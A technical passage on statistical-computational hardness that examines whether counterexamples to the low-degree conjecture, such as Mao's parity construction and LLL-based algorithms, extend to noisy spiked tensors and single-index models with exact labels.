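### Do the counterexamples reach spiked tensors?

The spiked tensor has independent noise, a symmetric signal and tolerance to further noise, so the conjecture would have implied that it is hard below λ = d^((k−2)/4). The conjecture can no longer support that conclusion. Restricting it to tensors does not rule out counterexamples, because Mao's construction extends to symmetric tensors of any order. The construction also extends to Gaussian entries if each bit is replaced by a random Gaussian number with the corresponding sign, since the test can recover the bits from the signs.

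Mao's test doesn't carry over to spiked tensors. If θ has entries ±1/√d, the signs of the signal satisfy exact parity equations, and without noise Gaussian elimination would find them. But at the efficient threshold for k = 4 and d = 10,000, the signal in each entry is only 0.0001 times the noise. The sign of an entry then carries as much information as if the noise had left it unchanged with probability 0.00008 and otherwise replaced it with a coin toss. Mao's test needs columns in which a multiple of log d entries are all unchanged, and the probability of this for even ten given entries is only about 10^(−41). List decoding has the same problem because it also needs many intact blocks of order log d bits. LLL requires almost perfect precision, and the test of Jia and Vijayaraghavan requires samples that lie almost exactly on a small subspace, whereas every copy of a spiked tensor contains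 full-strength noise in all directions.

Predictions of hardness are more likely to fail for single-index targets if the labels are exact. The LLL algorithm learns noiseless phase retrieval and the noiseless cosine from d + 1 samples, and the idea seems to extend to other targets. For example, the target y = z²·exp(−z²) has generative exponent 4, and an exact label narrows z down to four known values, ±a and ±b. Writing z as a combination of a and b with unknown coefficients −1, 0 or 1 again gives an equation in small integers. This suggests that d + 1 exact samples are enough in polynomial time, although low-degree polynomials need about d². The low-degree prediction is therefore credible only when the labels are noisy. Gaussian label noise leaves the generative exponent unchanged but removes the exact equation, and none of the algorithms in this section is known to work with such noise.

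Buhai and colleagues regard decades of failure to find a better algorithm, as with planted clique, as perhaps the strongest evidence of hardness. For new problems, such as those proposed for cryptographic schemes, they advise significant caution about hardness claims that rest on low-degree bounds alone. Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise is added. The spiked tensor has no known structure of this kind at the relevant noise level, but nobody has found a natural condition that would make the exclusion precise.
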